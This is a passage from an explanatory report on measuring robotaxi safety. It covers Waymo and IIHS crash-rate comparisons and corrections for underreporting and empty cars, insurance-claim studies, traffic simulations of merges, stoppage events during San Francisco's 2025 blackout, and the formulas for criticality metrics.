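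One way to correct the comparison is to add the human crashes that were never reported. If drivers fail to report a share *u* of their crashes, the true number is the reported number divided by 1 − *u*. With *u* at 32%, Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes rises by 47%. The method assumes that unreported human crashes resemble the minor crashes that robotaxi companies report. It also applies one national estimate of *u* everywhere, although reporting habits differ between cities, and Waymo's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

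Researchers can instead count only severe outcomes, such as serious injuries or airbag deployments, which people seldom hide. Waymo does not correct for underreporting of these outcomes, so any missing human crashes make its cars look worse by comparison. But severe crashes are few. The outcome must also mean the same thing for automated and human-driven cars, which rules out tow-aways. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Automated cars are usually the ones hit, so damage alone would not produce this pattern. Operators tow a car whenever it can't resume driving, even if only a sensor is damaged.

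Teoh and colleagues took a third approach, reading the companies' description of each incident and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name. This deals with both the legal reporting threshold and drivers' tendency not to report crashes, but it is subjective and slow.

### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues did their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, and IIHS paid for it. They started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They discarded 239 incidents because the car was not on a public road, a human was driving, or they did not consider the event a crash (for instance, a parking barrier coming down on a car). Two more had unusable descriptions, which left 736.

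All three researchers discussed any incident that no two of them had classed the same way. They classed 80 incidents as reportable to the police, 79 as possibly reportable and 577 as not reportable. The first two groups make up 22% of the total. They include 89 crashes with Waymo cars, 50 with Cruise cars and 10 with cars from Zoox, another robotaxi company. No human driver was in the car in 64 of the Waymo crashes.

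Waymo's cars drove 50 million driverless miles in that period and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

The interval accounts for chance but not for judgement calls, which could shift the result further. The study published only the result in the middle row below; the other two rows follow from its counts.

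| Driverless Waymo incidents included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The last row is an unfair comparison because it counts every robotaxi crash, however minor, but only those human crashes that were reported to the police. An analyst who made this comparison could conclude from the same reports that Waymo's cars crash nearly twice as often as people do.

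Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against a field that records police involvement. The police had been involved in 16% of the incidents they classed as not reportable, 42% of the possibly reportable ones and 68% of the reportable ones. They infer that their coding was consistent and, if anything, too hard on the automated cars. The coding does seem consistent, but it is doubtful that it was too hard on the automated cars, because those percentages imply about 180 incidents with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless incidents, about 83 of them involved the police, and Waymo's rate would be 59% lower than the human one. Officers may also attend a robotaxi's minor bump without filing a crash report, in which case 83 is too many and Waymo's rate would be lower still.

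The descriptions are a weak point because the operators write them. Jang repeated the exercise with a language model and classed 27% of a comparable set as reportable or possibly so. In nearly half of the incidents where another field named a police agency, the description did not mention the police and the model classed the incident as not reportable. Edits that should have made no difference also changed the model's classification in 18% of cases.

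### Results by city and type of crash

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin figure rests on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been about half the human rate.

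Pooling the cities made little difference to the overall result, even though over half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix while human mileage was split more evenly between Phoenix and Los Angeles. At the human crash rate for each city, Waymo would have had 192 crashes over the same miles. It had 64, which is 67% fewer.

The results by type of crash are less certain.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% interval |
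|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, Waymo car striking | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Rear-end, Waymo car struck | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 | 0.12–0.45 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

Waymo's cars very rarely drove into the back of another vehicle. The 40% reduction in being hit from behind is less certain, because the interval just includes 1, the value for no difference. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, compared with about 2.5 expected for human drivers over the same distance. The interval includes both a 62% reduction and almost four times the human rate, so the study can't show whether Waymo's cyclist crash rate is higher or lower than that of human drivers.

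No driverless Waymo car had a fatal crash in these 50 million miles. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal involvements in 221,992 million miles, or 0.022 per million, which equates to about 1.1 over the distance Waymo drove. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 33% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash, according to the Poisson formula used earlier for test mileage. By the rule of three, the absence of fatal crashes rules out only fatal crash rates above 2.7 times the human rate.

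### Empty cars

Waymo's rate of known injury crashes was 81% below the human rate, but part of that gap exists because some Waymo cars had no occupants to injure. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, while 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened with nobody on board. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the car was occupied.

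Fifteen of the 33 crashes with people in the Waymo car involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with six of the 31 crashes in which the car was empty. If the empty cars had carried people and their crashes had led to these outcomes as often as those of occupied cars, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. Waymo's rate for such crashes would then have been 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. That is close to the 68% reduction for crashes of all kinds, so most of the extra reduction in injury crashes may be due to cars driving empty.

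Jang compared the share of crashes that hurt someone and found a larger effect. Among crashes severe enough for the comparison, someone was hurt in 66% of those with human drivers, 28% of those with all driverless cars and 44% of those with occupied driverless cars. Leaving out the empty cars therefore shrinks the gap with human drivers by about 42%. This correction has its own flaw, because a car with a paying passenger may take different routes at different times from a car on its way to a charger.

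Waymo replies that its injury counts include pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, whom an empty robotaxi can still injure. It also notes that the airbags in its cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is a strong reply to the suspicion that empty cars explain most of the reduction in injuries, but it doesn't rule out that they explain part of it. Having fewer people at risk may also be a real benefit, if empty trips don't add too much traffic.

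### Waymo's own studies

Waymo's own researchers have published several comparisons. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million*, found 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by much the same team, covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes with injuries were also significantly less frequent than for human drivers.

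Waymo's September 2026 figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June, on surface streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human-driver benchmark, 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

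| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

In the longer record, Waymo's cars injure fewer cyclists per mile than human drivers do, and their injury rate in Austin, after 21 million miles, is 84% below the benchmark. The IIHS study had left both points open. Front-to-rear collisions have fallen least and now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of the human ones. Waymo's table doesn't show which vehicle struck the other, but the earlier data suggest that other drivers run into Waymo's cars far more often than the reverse.

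These figures deserve some caution. Without the correction for under-reporting, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The figures also pool every software version.

Waymo writes that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, but the reporting order has changed and now seems slightly narrower. If another driver bumps a Waymo car, a passenger complains of a sore neck without going to hospital, and the damage stays under $1,000, the text no longer appears to require a report. Such cases are probably few, and Waymo may report them anyway, but they would belong to its most common type of crash.

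The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles there, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Without its correction for under-reporting, Waymo's figure falls to about 4.6, which is still 3.6 times as high. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, removing the correction makes the two sources agree almost exactly. The remaining gap in San Francisco is probably due to geography, because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surroundings, while Waymo weights its benchmark by where its cars drive, including the densest streets. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be 47% below the IIHS benchmark, instead of 90% below its own. Waymo's method seems better in principle, since suburban driving is a poor guide to driving downtown. Outsiders can also check it, because the company publishes the crashes and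 miles for each small area.

Waymo does not yet publish a comparison for deaths and says it has driven too few miles for one. At the human rate from the IIHS study, a fleet that drove 271 million miles would be involved in about six fatal crashes. Waymo could show a lower rate with 95% confidence only if it had zero or one over that distance.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims allow a comparison that doesn't depend on police reports. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo on two studies of third-party liability claims, which other people make when they hold the insured driver responsible for damage or injury. Luigi Di Lillo led both studies, and his co-authors included Waymo researchers. In the first, which covered 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo had no injury claims and 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, 76% fewer than the 3.26 for privately insured drivers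 in the same postal areas.

The second study, by Swiss Re and Waymo, covered 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo's fleet was compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment, so new safety equipment in Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

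Unlike crash counts, liability claims also depend on who was responsible. If another driver runs into a stationary robotaxi, that counts as a Waymo crash but should rarely lead to a liability claim against Waymo. This probably helps explain why the reduction in claims is so large.

Chen and Shladover, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, object that the first study used an estimate of human mileage and combined San Francisco with Phoenix, two very different places to drive. The data also belong to the companies, so outsiders can't rerun the calculation as they can with police reports.

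### The RAVE checklist

Written recommendations now exist for many of these choices. The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), published in 2025 by John Scanlon of Waymo and 14 co-authors, lists problems in comparing crash records after deployment and ways to handle them. It recommends that researchers reconcile the reporting rules for the fleet and the human benchmark, and align the benchmark with the places where the fleet drives. Teoh and colleagues cite the checklist for their decision to count every "maybe" as a reportable crash.

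It also recommends stating crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, so they look equally good. But the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark, and the second has 50% fewer.

Teoh and Kidd of IIHS, Di Lillo, and several Waymo researchers helped write the checklist. Its authors also produced most of the studies described here, so it is a weak guarantee of independence. It is more useful as a way for readers to check, item by item, what a study left out. According to Waymo, the checklist is on its way to becoming an international standard.

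### Cummings's calculation

Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former NHTSA safety adviser, reached a much less favourable conclusion from Californian data on Cruise, Waymo and Zoox. According to Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, she found a relatively high number of crashes. She attributed them to "phantom braking", or braking for no visible reason, and to the cars' trouble coping with how people drive.

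Without naming Cummings, Waymo describes a mistake that can make a fleet look worse than it is, which is to count crashes per mile for human drivers but vehicles in crashes per mile for the fleet. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles. If a robotaxi also drives 100 miles and then collides with somebody, its rate is one per 100 miles, the same as theirs. An analyst who compares that rate with 0.5 will wrongly conclude that the robotaxi is twice as dangerous.

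In American police data, the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. The national rate for 2022 is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and only the second figure is comparable with a fleet's record. Land Line reports Cummings's figure for human drivers as 224 non-fatal crashes. If this is per 100 million miles, the usual unit in American statistics, it equals 2.24 per million miles and seems to count crashes, not crashed vehicles.

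Reporting thresholds could add to the error. All 372 driverless incidents in the IIHS data amount to 7.45 per million miles, or 3.3 times 2.24. This does not reconstruct her calculation, but it shows how the two mistakes together could make a lower crash rate look much higher.

Waymo's correction seems decisive on the crash rate, but it doesn't address what Cummings wrote about braking. A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still stop without cause often enough to be a nuisance or a danger to the cars behind. The front-to-rear collisions in Waymo's own table suggest that this deserves attention.

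### Which human drivers?

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues concede that beating this benchmark does not make a fleet "safe", because it reflects how people drive rather than how well they could drive. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, treats human impairment as part of the cars' advantage. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), he says the cars are safer, "on a limited scale", than drivers who can be impaired or drowsy.

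Both comparisons are legitimate. A city that wants to know what happens if robotaxis replace ordinary driving needs a comparison with the average driver, because robotaxis would replace drunk drivers too. A sober person choosing between driving and taking a robotaxi needs a stricter benchmark, the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers. Waymo would have trouble calculating that rate because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Its simulations use a computational model of an attentive driver instead.

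An invented example suggests how much the average human crash rate might mislead. If drunk drivers covered 2% of all miles and had 15% of all crashes, leaving them out would lower the human rate by 13% and shrink Waymo's advantage in the IIHS study from 68% to 63%. Careful drivers would need a crash rate below a third of the average to match Waymo. The best drivers might achieve that, especially for severe crashes, where alcohol and speed play a larger part, but it seems unlikely for sober drivers as a group.

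Waymo uses an internal process to decide, before releasing new software, whether its cars are safe enough. It uses the crash record afterwards to check that process, and does not treat the comparison with human drivers as proof that the cars are safe enough.

### Other cities, freeways and companies

In January 2026, Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* answered "We Don't Know." The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo's cars endanger people 80% to 90% less often by a wide range of measures. Bloomberg's headline is about all autonomous vehicles, while The Argument's is only about Waymo. The evidence for Waymo is strong on the streets where it has driven, but it does not extend to autonomous vehicles in general.

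All of Waymo's rates exclude freeways, because the company had driven too few miles on them for a comparison. Its advantage has held as it added Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, so new cities are less of a concern than they were. The reduction in injury crashes still varies, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. None of its five areas gets appreciable snow, so a city with icy winters would be a much bigger change than any it has added so far.

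One company's crash record is a poor guide to another's. Chen and Shladover compared Waymo's and Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco up to August 2023 with Uber's human drivers on the same city streets in 2020. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than Uber's drivers, and Cruise had more, but they considered the samples too small to draw a conclusion about safety. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

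Jang's method doesn't need mileage data because it compares only the mix of crash types. The share of automated cars' crashes that involved a single vehicle was between a fifth and a little over half of the share for human drivers, depending on the definitions. For crashes in which one car turns across another's path, the share was between a quarter and a half of the human share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, while human drivers overall strike and are struck equally often. If automated cars brake abruptly and get hit more often as a result, this ratio overstates their safety.

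The method can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers, since a fleet with a reassuring mix of crashes could still crash far too often. It also reveals little about the smaller companies, because Waymo accounted for 79% of the 576 driverless incidents from 2021 to 2024. Analysts who identify driverless cars by selecting reports that list no operator will find almost only Waymo's, because Cruise listed a remote operator.

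Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month and place, separately for driving with and without a human supervisor. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order, saying that this would change the order's focus and burden and that the agency could request mileage in individual investigations. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and the proposal could be considered again then. For now, an outsider can count the crashes that Zoox reports but has too little mileage data to tell whether the number is high or low for the distance driven.

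## How is the effect on traffic as a whole measured?

To measure how automated cars affect traffic as a whole, researchers have to look at all the traffic on a road, including the cars that people drive. A low crash rate for a robotaxi fleet doesn't show that the roads around it have become safer. Suppose a robotaxi leaves no room for a merging car, whose driver stops at the end of the ramp and gets hit from behind. The crash will probably be missing from the fleet's record, because the robotaxi touched nothing and didn't brake or steer. Automated cars can also increase the total amount of driving and cause congestion.

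### Flow, density and mean speed

Flow (*q*, in vehicles per hour), density (*k*, in vehicles per kilometre) and mean speed (*v*) are related by

*q* = *k* × *v*.

At 90 km/h, the vehicles that will pass a point in the next hour are now on the 90 kilometres of road before it, so their number is 90 times the density in vehicles per kilometre.

*Quantifying the Impact of Automated Vehicles on Traffic* (Sigl, Prins and colleagues, 2023) analysed drone videos of three-lane German motorways. In one group of recordings, 3,338 vehicles an hour passed at about 93 km/h, which implies a density of 36 vehicles per kilometre. In another group, the speed was almost the same but the flow was 1,740 vehicles an hour, so the density was about 19.

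Speed drops as density rises. The simplest model of this relationship, which Bruce Greenshields published in 1935, is a straight line. Suppose a lane's mean speed is 100 km/h when it is nearly empty and zero at 100 vehicles per kilometre. At 20 vehicles per kilometre, the mean speed is 80 km/h and the flow is 1,600 vehicles an hour. The flow peaks at 2,500 when the density is 50. At a density of 80, the speed is only 20 km/h and the flow is 1,600 again. Traffic engineers call the curve of flow against density the fundamental diagram. Flow alone is a poor measure because the same flow can occur in light traffic and in a near jam.

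Automated cars can change the curve itself. A lane carries 2,400 cars an hour if one passes every 1.5 seconds, but only 1,800 if cautious automated cars keep 2 seconds apart.

### Simulated merges

Most research on mixed traffic uses simulations in which researchers replace a growing share of the human drivers with automated cars. *Comparative Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Strategies at Highway Merges* (Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues, Delft University of Technology, 2020) simulates a two-lane motorway with an on-ramp and a 300-metre acceleration lane, and compares two kinds of automated car. Reactive cars respond to a merging vehicle only when its centre has crossed the lane boundary, while predictive cars respond as soon as the merge begins and can slow down beforehand for a vehicle still on the ramp.

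Automated vehicles made up 0, 10, 30, 50 or 90% of traffic on the main road, and either 250 or 750 vehicles an hour entered from the ramp. The team ran each combination ten times, simulating half an hour of traffic each time.

As the share of reactive cars rose, human drivers merged later and at lower speeds, and more of them abandoned the lane change partway. With half the cars reactive and a busy ramp, drivers abandoned 30 lane changes. With predictive cars, they abandoned less than one on average, whatever the share of those cars. The risk to the merging driver, calculated from the probability and energy of a collision, peaked about halfway through the merge in front of a reactive car but stayed low throughout in front of a predictive one.

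Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues conclude that the harm from reactive cars becomes prominent above a penetration rate of 10%, but the threshold is imprecise because the next rate they tested was 30%. They also conclude that predictive cars leave safety roughly unchanged at any penetration rate. The results for abandoned merges and the risk score support this, but conflicts, in which two vehicles pass the same spot less than half a second apart, increased with both kinds of car, although less with predictive ones. The team attributes the increase partly to the gentler acceleration of automated cars, which shortens the time between vehicles.

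The results also depend on how people drive in the model. The simulated humans notice a merging car at any distance, make room for it, and can estimate how the cars around them will accelerate. The automated cars have idealised sensors and never change lanes. Real drivers are less alert and less polite, so the model may exaggerate how much worse reactive cars are than human drivers. The comparison between reactive and predictive cars is more reliable. When the team gave every vehicle the same acceleration model, a busy ramp led to 411 conflicts when cars handled merges reactively and six when they handled them predictively. These figures count conflicts, and the team left crash rates for later work.

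### Safety and efficiency together

Some researchers measure both safety and traffic efficiency, because a road can become safer and slower at once. Andreotti and Selpi (2025), in *New microscopic indicators for evaluating traffic efficiency and safety*, simulated a three-lane road with a ramp in Gothenburg. They used the real traffic flow from 24 hours in April 2019 and replaced between 0 and 100% of the human-driven cars with automated ones, in steps of ten percentage points.

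Their efficiency index compares each car with its neighbours. For a car with speed *s*, a leader with speed *s*(L), a gap *d*₁ ahead and a gap *d*₂ behind, it is

*EI* = [1 − (*s*/*s*(L) − 1)²] × e^(−|*d*₁ − *d*₂| / (*d*₁ + *d*₂)).

The index is 1 when the speeds match and the gaps are equal. To include safety, Andreotti and Selpi multiply it by 1 − e^(−*TTC*) whenever a car is closing in on the one ahead, where *TTC* is the time in seconds until the two would collide at their present speeds.

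In the rush hour, replacing all human-driven cars with automated ones raised the efficiency index by 13.5% before the ramp and 19.8% after it. The index hardly rose until the share of automated cars exceeded 20%. On the ramp itself, the index was 3.5% lower at shares of 10% and 20% than with human drivers alone.

The combined index was almost identical to the efficiency index, so it adds little information about safety. Even when a collision is only four seconds away, the safety factor lowers the result by less than 2%. Andreotti and Selpi therefore tried a version with an extra penalty whenever a car is faster than the one ahead. With the heaviest penalty, the gain after the ramp was 27.6%. But the extra penalty is the same whether the car is slowly catching up or about to crash.

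Part of the gain follows from the assumptions. The human drivers prefer different speeds, on average 21% above the limit, while every automated car aims for exactly the limit. The index is highest when speeds match, so it rises as automated cars replace human drivers. The settings for the automated cars come from a 2010 paper, which predates any commercial robotaxi service.

The Delft simulation uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how one car follows another, to represent human drivers, while the Gothenburg simulation uses it to represent automated cars. This seems a good reason to trust comparisons within each simulation more than the absolute numbers.

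### Roadside cameras

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Network-level Safety Metrics for Overall Traffic Safety Assessment*, used ten hours of daytime video from each of six cameras along Interstate 10 in Arizona. Software tracked the vehicles, and the team calculated six measures for every ten-minute interval. They compared these with the average number of crashes at the same place and time of day from 2015 to 2019.

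| Measure | Strength of correlation with crashes (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Share of vehicles over the speed limit | 0.56 |
| Differences in speed between vehicles | 0.53 |
| Density, adjusted for vehicle length | 0.47 |
| Mix of small and large vehicles | 0.33 |
| Changes in speed by each vehicle | 0.31 |
| Variation in time to collision between clusters of vehicles | 0.31 |
| For comparison: traffic volume | 0.04 |
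| For comparison: average time to collision between single vehicles | 0.01 |

Together, the six measures account for 58% of the variation in crash counts, but only 27% of the variation in sideswipe crashes. The prediction error was about 80% larger on a stretch of road left out of the fitting. Density correlates with crashes much more strongly than volume does, another sign that volume alone is a poor measure.

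The correlation with speeding is negative, meaning that crashes were rarer when more vehicles broke the limit. This is probably because people can speed only when the road is fairly empty, and few crashes happen then. The other correlations may also partly reflect the time of day. Chen and colleagues matched a few days of video with a five-year average, so they did not measure the traffic just before each crash.

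This method needs no model of how people or automated cars drive. But Chen and colleagues did not separate automated vehicles from the rest, so anyone who uses their results to predict the effect of automation must assume that a pattern among human drivers will persist. For example, if automated cars all drove at the same speed, the predicted number of crashes would fall, even if the cars had a new fault such as overlooking debris on the road.

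### Comparing traffic before and after

Sigl and colleagues, most of whom work at BMW, want to detect any change in traffic, including changes that nobody thought to look for. They take two recordings, real or simulated, and pick out one kind of situation, such as lane changes. For each recording they calculate speeds, accelerations, time gaps and similar quantities, then use a statistical test (Welch's test) to check whether the averages differ.

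They separate the situations because an overall average would hide the rare ones. For example, if an automated car behaved strangely only when someone overtook it on the right, the mean speed on the motorway would barely change.

The method distinguished the dense and the lighter motorway traffic on every measure. But when the team tried to recreate the dense traffic in simulation, the cars averaged 118 km/h instead of 93, and their speeds varied only about a quarter as much. An error of 25 km/h in the human-driven baseline could easily be larger than the effect of adding automated cars. The paper describes how to measure that effect but gives no figures for it, and the automated function in its simulation is only a simple lane-keeping assistant.

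Comparing averages can miss a change in risk. If every driver keeps two seconds from the car ahead, and a year later half keep one second and half keep three, the average is unchanged, but many more people are driving too close. A statistically significant difference is also not necessarily dangerous, because with enough data the test will detect trivial changes.

An analyst who uses real recordings does not need to assume how people or automated cars behave, but has to assume that nothing else changed between the recordings. Sigl and colleagues compare only recordings with similar weather and roads, but do not account for the time of day, the day of the week or the season.

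### Empty miles

The number of crashes depends on how far cars drive as well as on how often they crash per mile. Robotaxis drive without passengers while they wait for a request and on the way to a pickup. In *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim found that Waymo's cars had a passenger for 53.6% of the 86 million miles they drove in California from August 2023 to December 2025. The share was 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55 to 57% from mid-2025.

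In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of them without a rider, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Mileage rose by 18% while rides fell by 3%, and about 85% of the additional miles were empty. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that Waymo may be preparing new areas, or that a pause in freeway service left the cars badly distributed.

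The IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was 0.32 times the human rate. If half of all robotaxi miles are empty, the fleet drives two miles for every mile with a passenger, so the ratio per passenger-carrying mile is 0.64. With the share of empty miles from the third quarter, it would be 0.61, and with the share from the first month, 0.89. These ratios are only illustrative, because the data behind the 0.32 cover several cities, end in 2024 and exclude freeways.

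Human-driven taxis also travel empty. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that services such as Uber and Lyft do so for more than 40% of their miles. If their drivers crash as often per mile as other people and drive 40% of their miles empty, their crash rate per passenger-carrying mile is 1.67 times the average human rate. Waymo's rate, at 0.61 times the average, would be 63% below that. The correction therefore matters most when a robotaxi replaces a private car, a bus ride or a walk, or when the passenger would otherwise have stayed at home.

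Counting empty miles can also make an improvement look larger. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, counting any contact, compared with 291 in the second. The rate fell 41% per mile but 34% per passenger-carrying mile. An empty car takes up as much road as a full one, and crash rates don't include the congestion it adds.

### Blocked roads and delayed ambulances

A robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance can do serious harm without a collision. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the state's robotaxi services, once noted that its programmes did not require detailed reports of such stops. It has since defined a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help.

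The best data come from 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights in nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) reported 1,593 stoppage events in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., with 829 of its cars operating there at some point. In more than 96% of these events, the car drove on by itself. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is the number of stops, not cars.

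The city recorded far fewer incidents. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, with one vehicle held up for 41 minutes. A stationary Waymo car also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

The true number of obstructions probably lies between the city's count of 42 and Waymo's count of 1,593. Waymo's count includes cars that were waiting in ordinary congestion or behind another stopped vehicle. SFMTA says the city's count is too low because its staff prioritized the emergency over paperwork.

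Neither count shows how long each car blocked the road, and Waymo declined to say at a hearing in March 2026. Duration matters because total delay grows faster than the length of the blockage. Suppose ten cars a minute arrive on a single-lane street, and 30 a minute can leave once the street is clear. A two-minute blockage creates a queue of 20 cars, which takes another minute to clear, and the drivers lose a total of 30 minutes. A ten-minute blockage creates a queue of 100 cars, which takes another five minutes to clear, and the drivers lose a total of 750 minutes. The second blockage lasts five times as long and causes 25 times the delay, but each would count as one stoppage event.

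Other records are even less complete, with no rate per mile and no comparison with human drivers, who also get in the way of ambulances. San Francisco's fire department tracked 55 cases of interference in six months of 2023, according to KALW (2023). KQED reports that Waymo's cars caused a "traffic meltdown" during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. That month, the federal regulator NHTSA demanded fixes after documenting several cases in which automated cars blocked ambulances and fire engines, according to OECD's *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders* (2026).

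In the one figure Hubbard gives with a known mileage, Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter. Many of these stops may not have blocked anyone. Better data may follow, because the California Department of Motor Vehicles lists immobilised driverless cars among its reporting items. SFMTA wants the commission to publish the number, duration and location of stoppage events, details that Waymo treats as confidential in its regular reports.

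### High penetration on real roads

Almost none of the predicted effects of high penetration have been observable on real roads. According to Our World in Data, driverless taxis still made up a fraction of taxi trips in California in data up to September 2025, and taxis are a small part of traffic. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles up to mid-2026 are less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. Driverless cars make up a higher share of traffic on some streets in San Francisco, but probably still far below the 30 to 100% at which the simulated effects become large.

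The San Francisco blackout offered a rare chance to observe many automated cars on the same streets. Hundreds of cars depended on the same remote staff, and when requests surged at about 5 p.m., many of the cars had to wait at once. The merge simulations could not have shown this problem because each car in them succeeds or fails independently.

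## How is the danger of a single interaction scored?

Engineers use criticality metrics to measure how close two vehicles came to a collision, which traffic measures and counts of blocked roads don't show. Researchers proposed the first of these metrics in the 1960s, when they began to study near-crashes as well as crashes. Most metrics depend on an assumption about how the road users will move next, and two metrics with different assumptions can rank the same scenes differently.

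### Six common metrics

Suppose one car follows another in the same lane at speed *v*, with a gap *d* between them. The closing speed *u* is *v* minus the leading car's speed. The friction coefficient *μ* describes the grip between tyres and road, and is about 0.8 on dry asphalt. Multiplying it by the gravitational acceleration *g* gives the hardest braking the tyres allow, about 7.8 m/s² on dry asphalt.

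The last column of the table shows the metrics applied to the start of the earlier cut-in, when the gap is 6 metres and the robotaxi is travelling at 15 metres per second and the other car at 9.

| Metric | Formula | Assumed motion | Cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time headway | *d*/*v* | The following car keeps its speed | 0.4 s |
| Time-to-collision | *d*/*u* | Both cars keep their speeds | 1.0 s |
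| Time-to-brake | *d*/*u* − *u*/(2*μg*) | Both keep their speeds until the following car brakes as hard as it can | 0.6 s |
| Required deceleration | *u*²/(2*d*) | The leading car keeps its speed and the following car brakes evenly from now on | 3 m/s² |
| Brake threat number | required deceleration/(*μg*) | The same | 0.38 |
| Post-encroachment time | time the second road user enters the shared area − time the first one leaves it | None, because both times are observed | Not applicable |

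Time headway is the time the following car needs to reach the point where the leading car's rear is now. It can be very short even when the cars are not on course to collide. Once the robotaxi had slowed to 9 metres per second, it was 0.6 metres behind the other car, a headway of less than a tenth of a second. The time-to-collision at that moment was infinite because the gap had stopped shrinking. An analyst who looked only at time-to-collision would therefore miss how dangerously close the two cars were.

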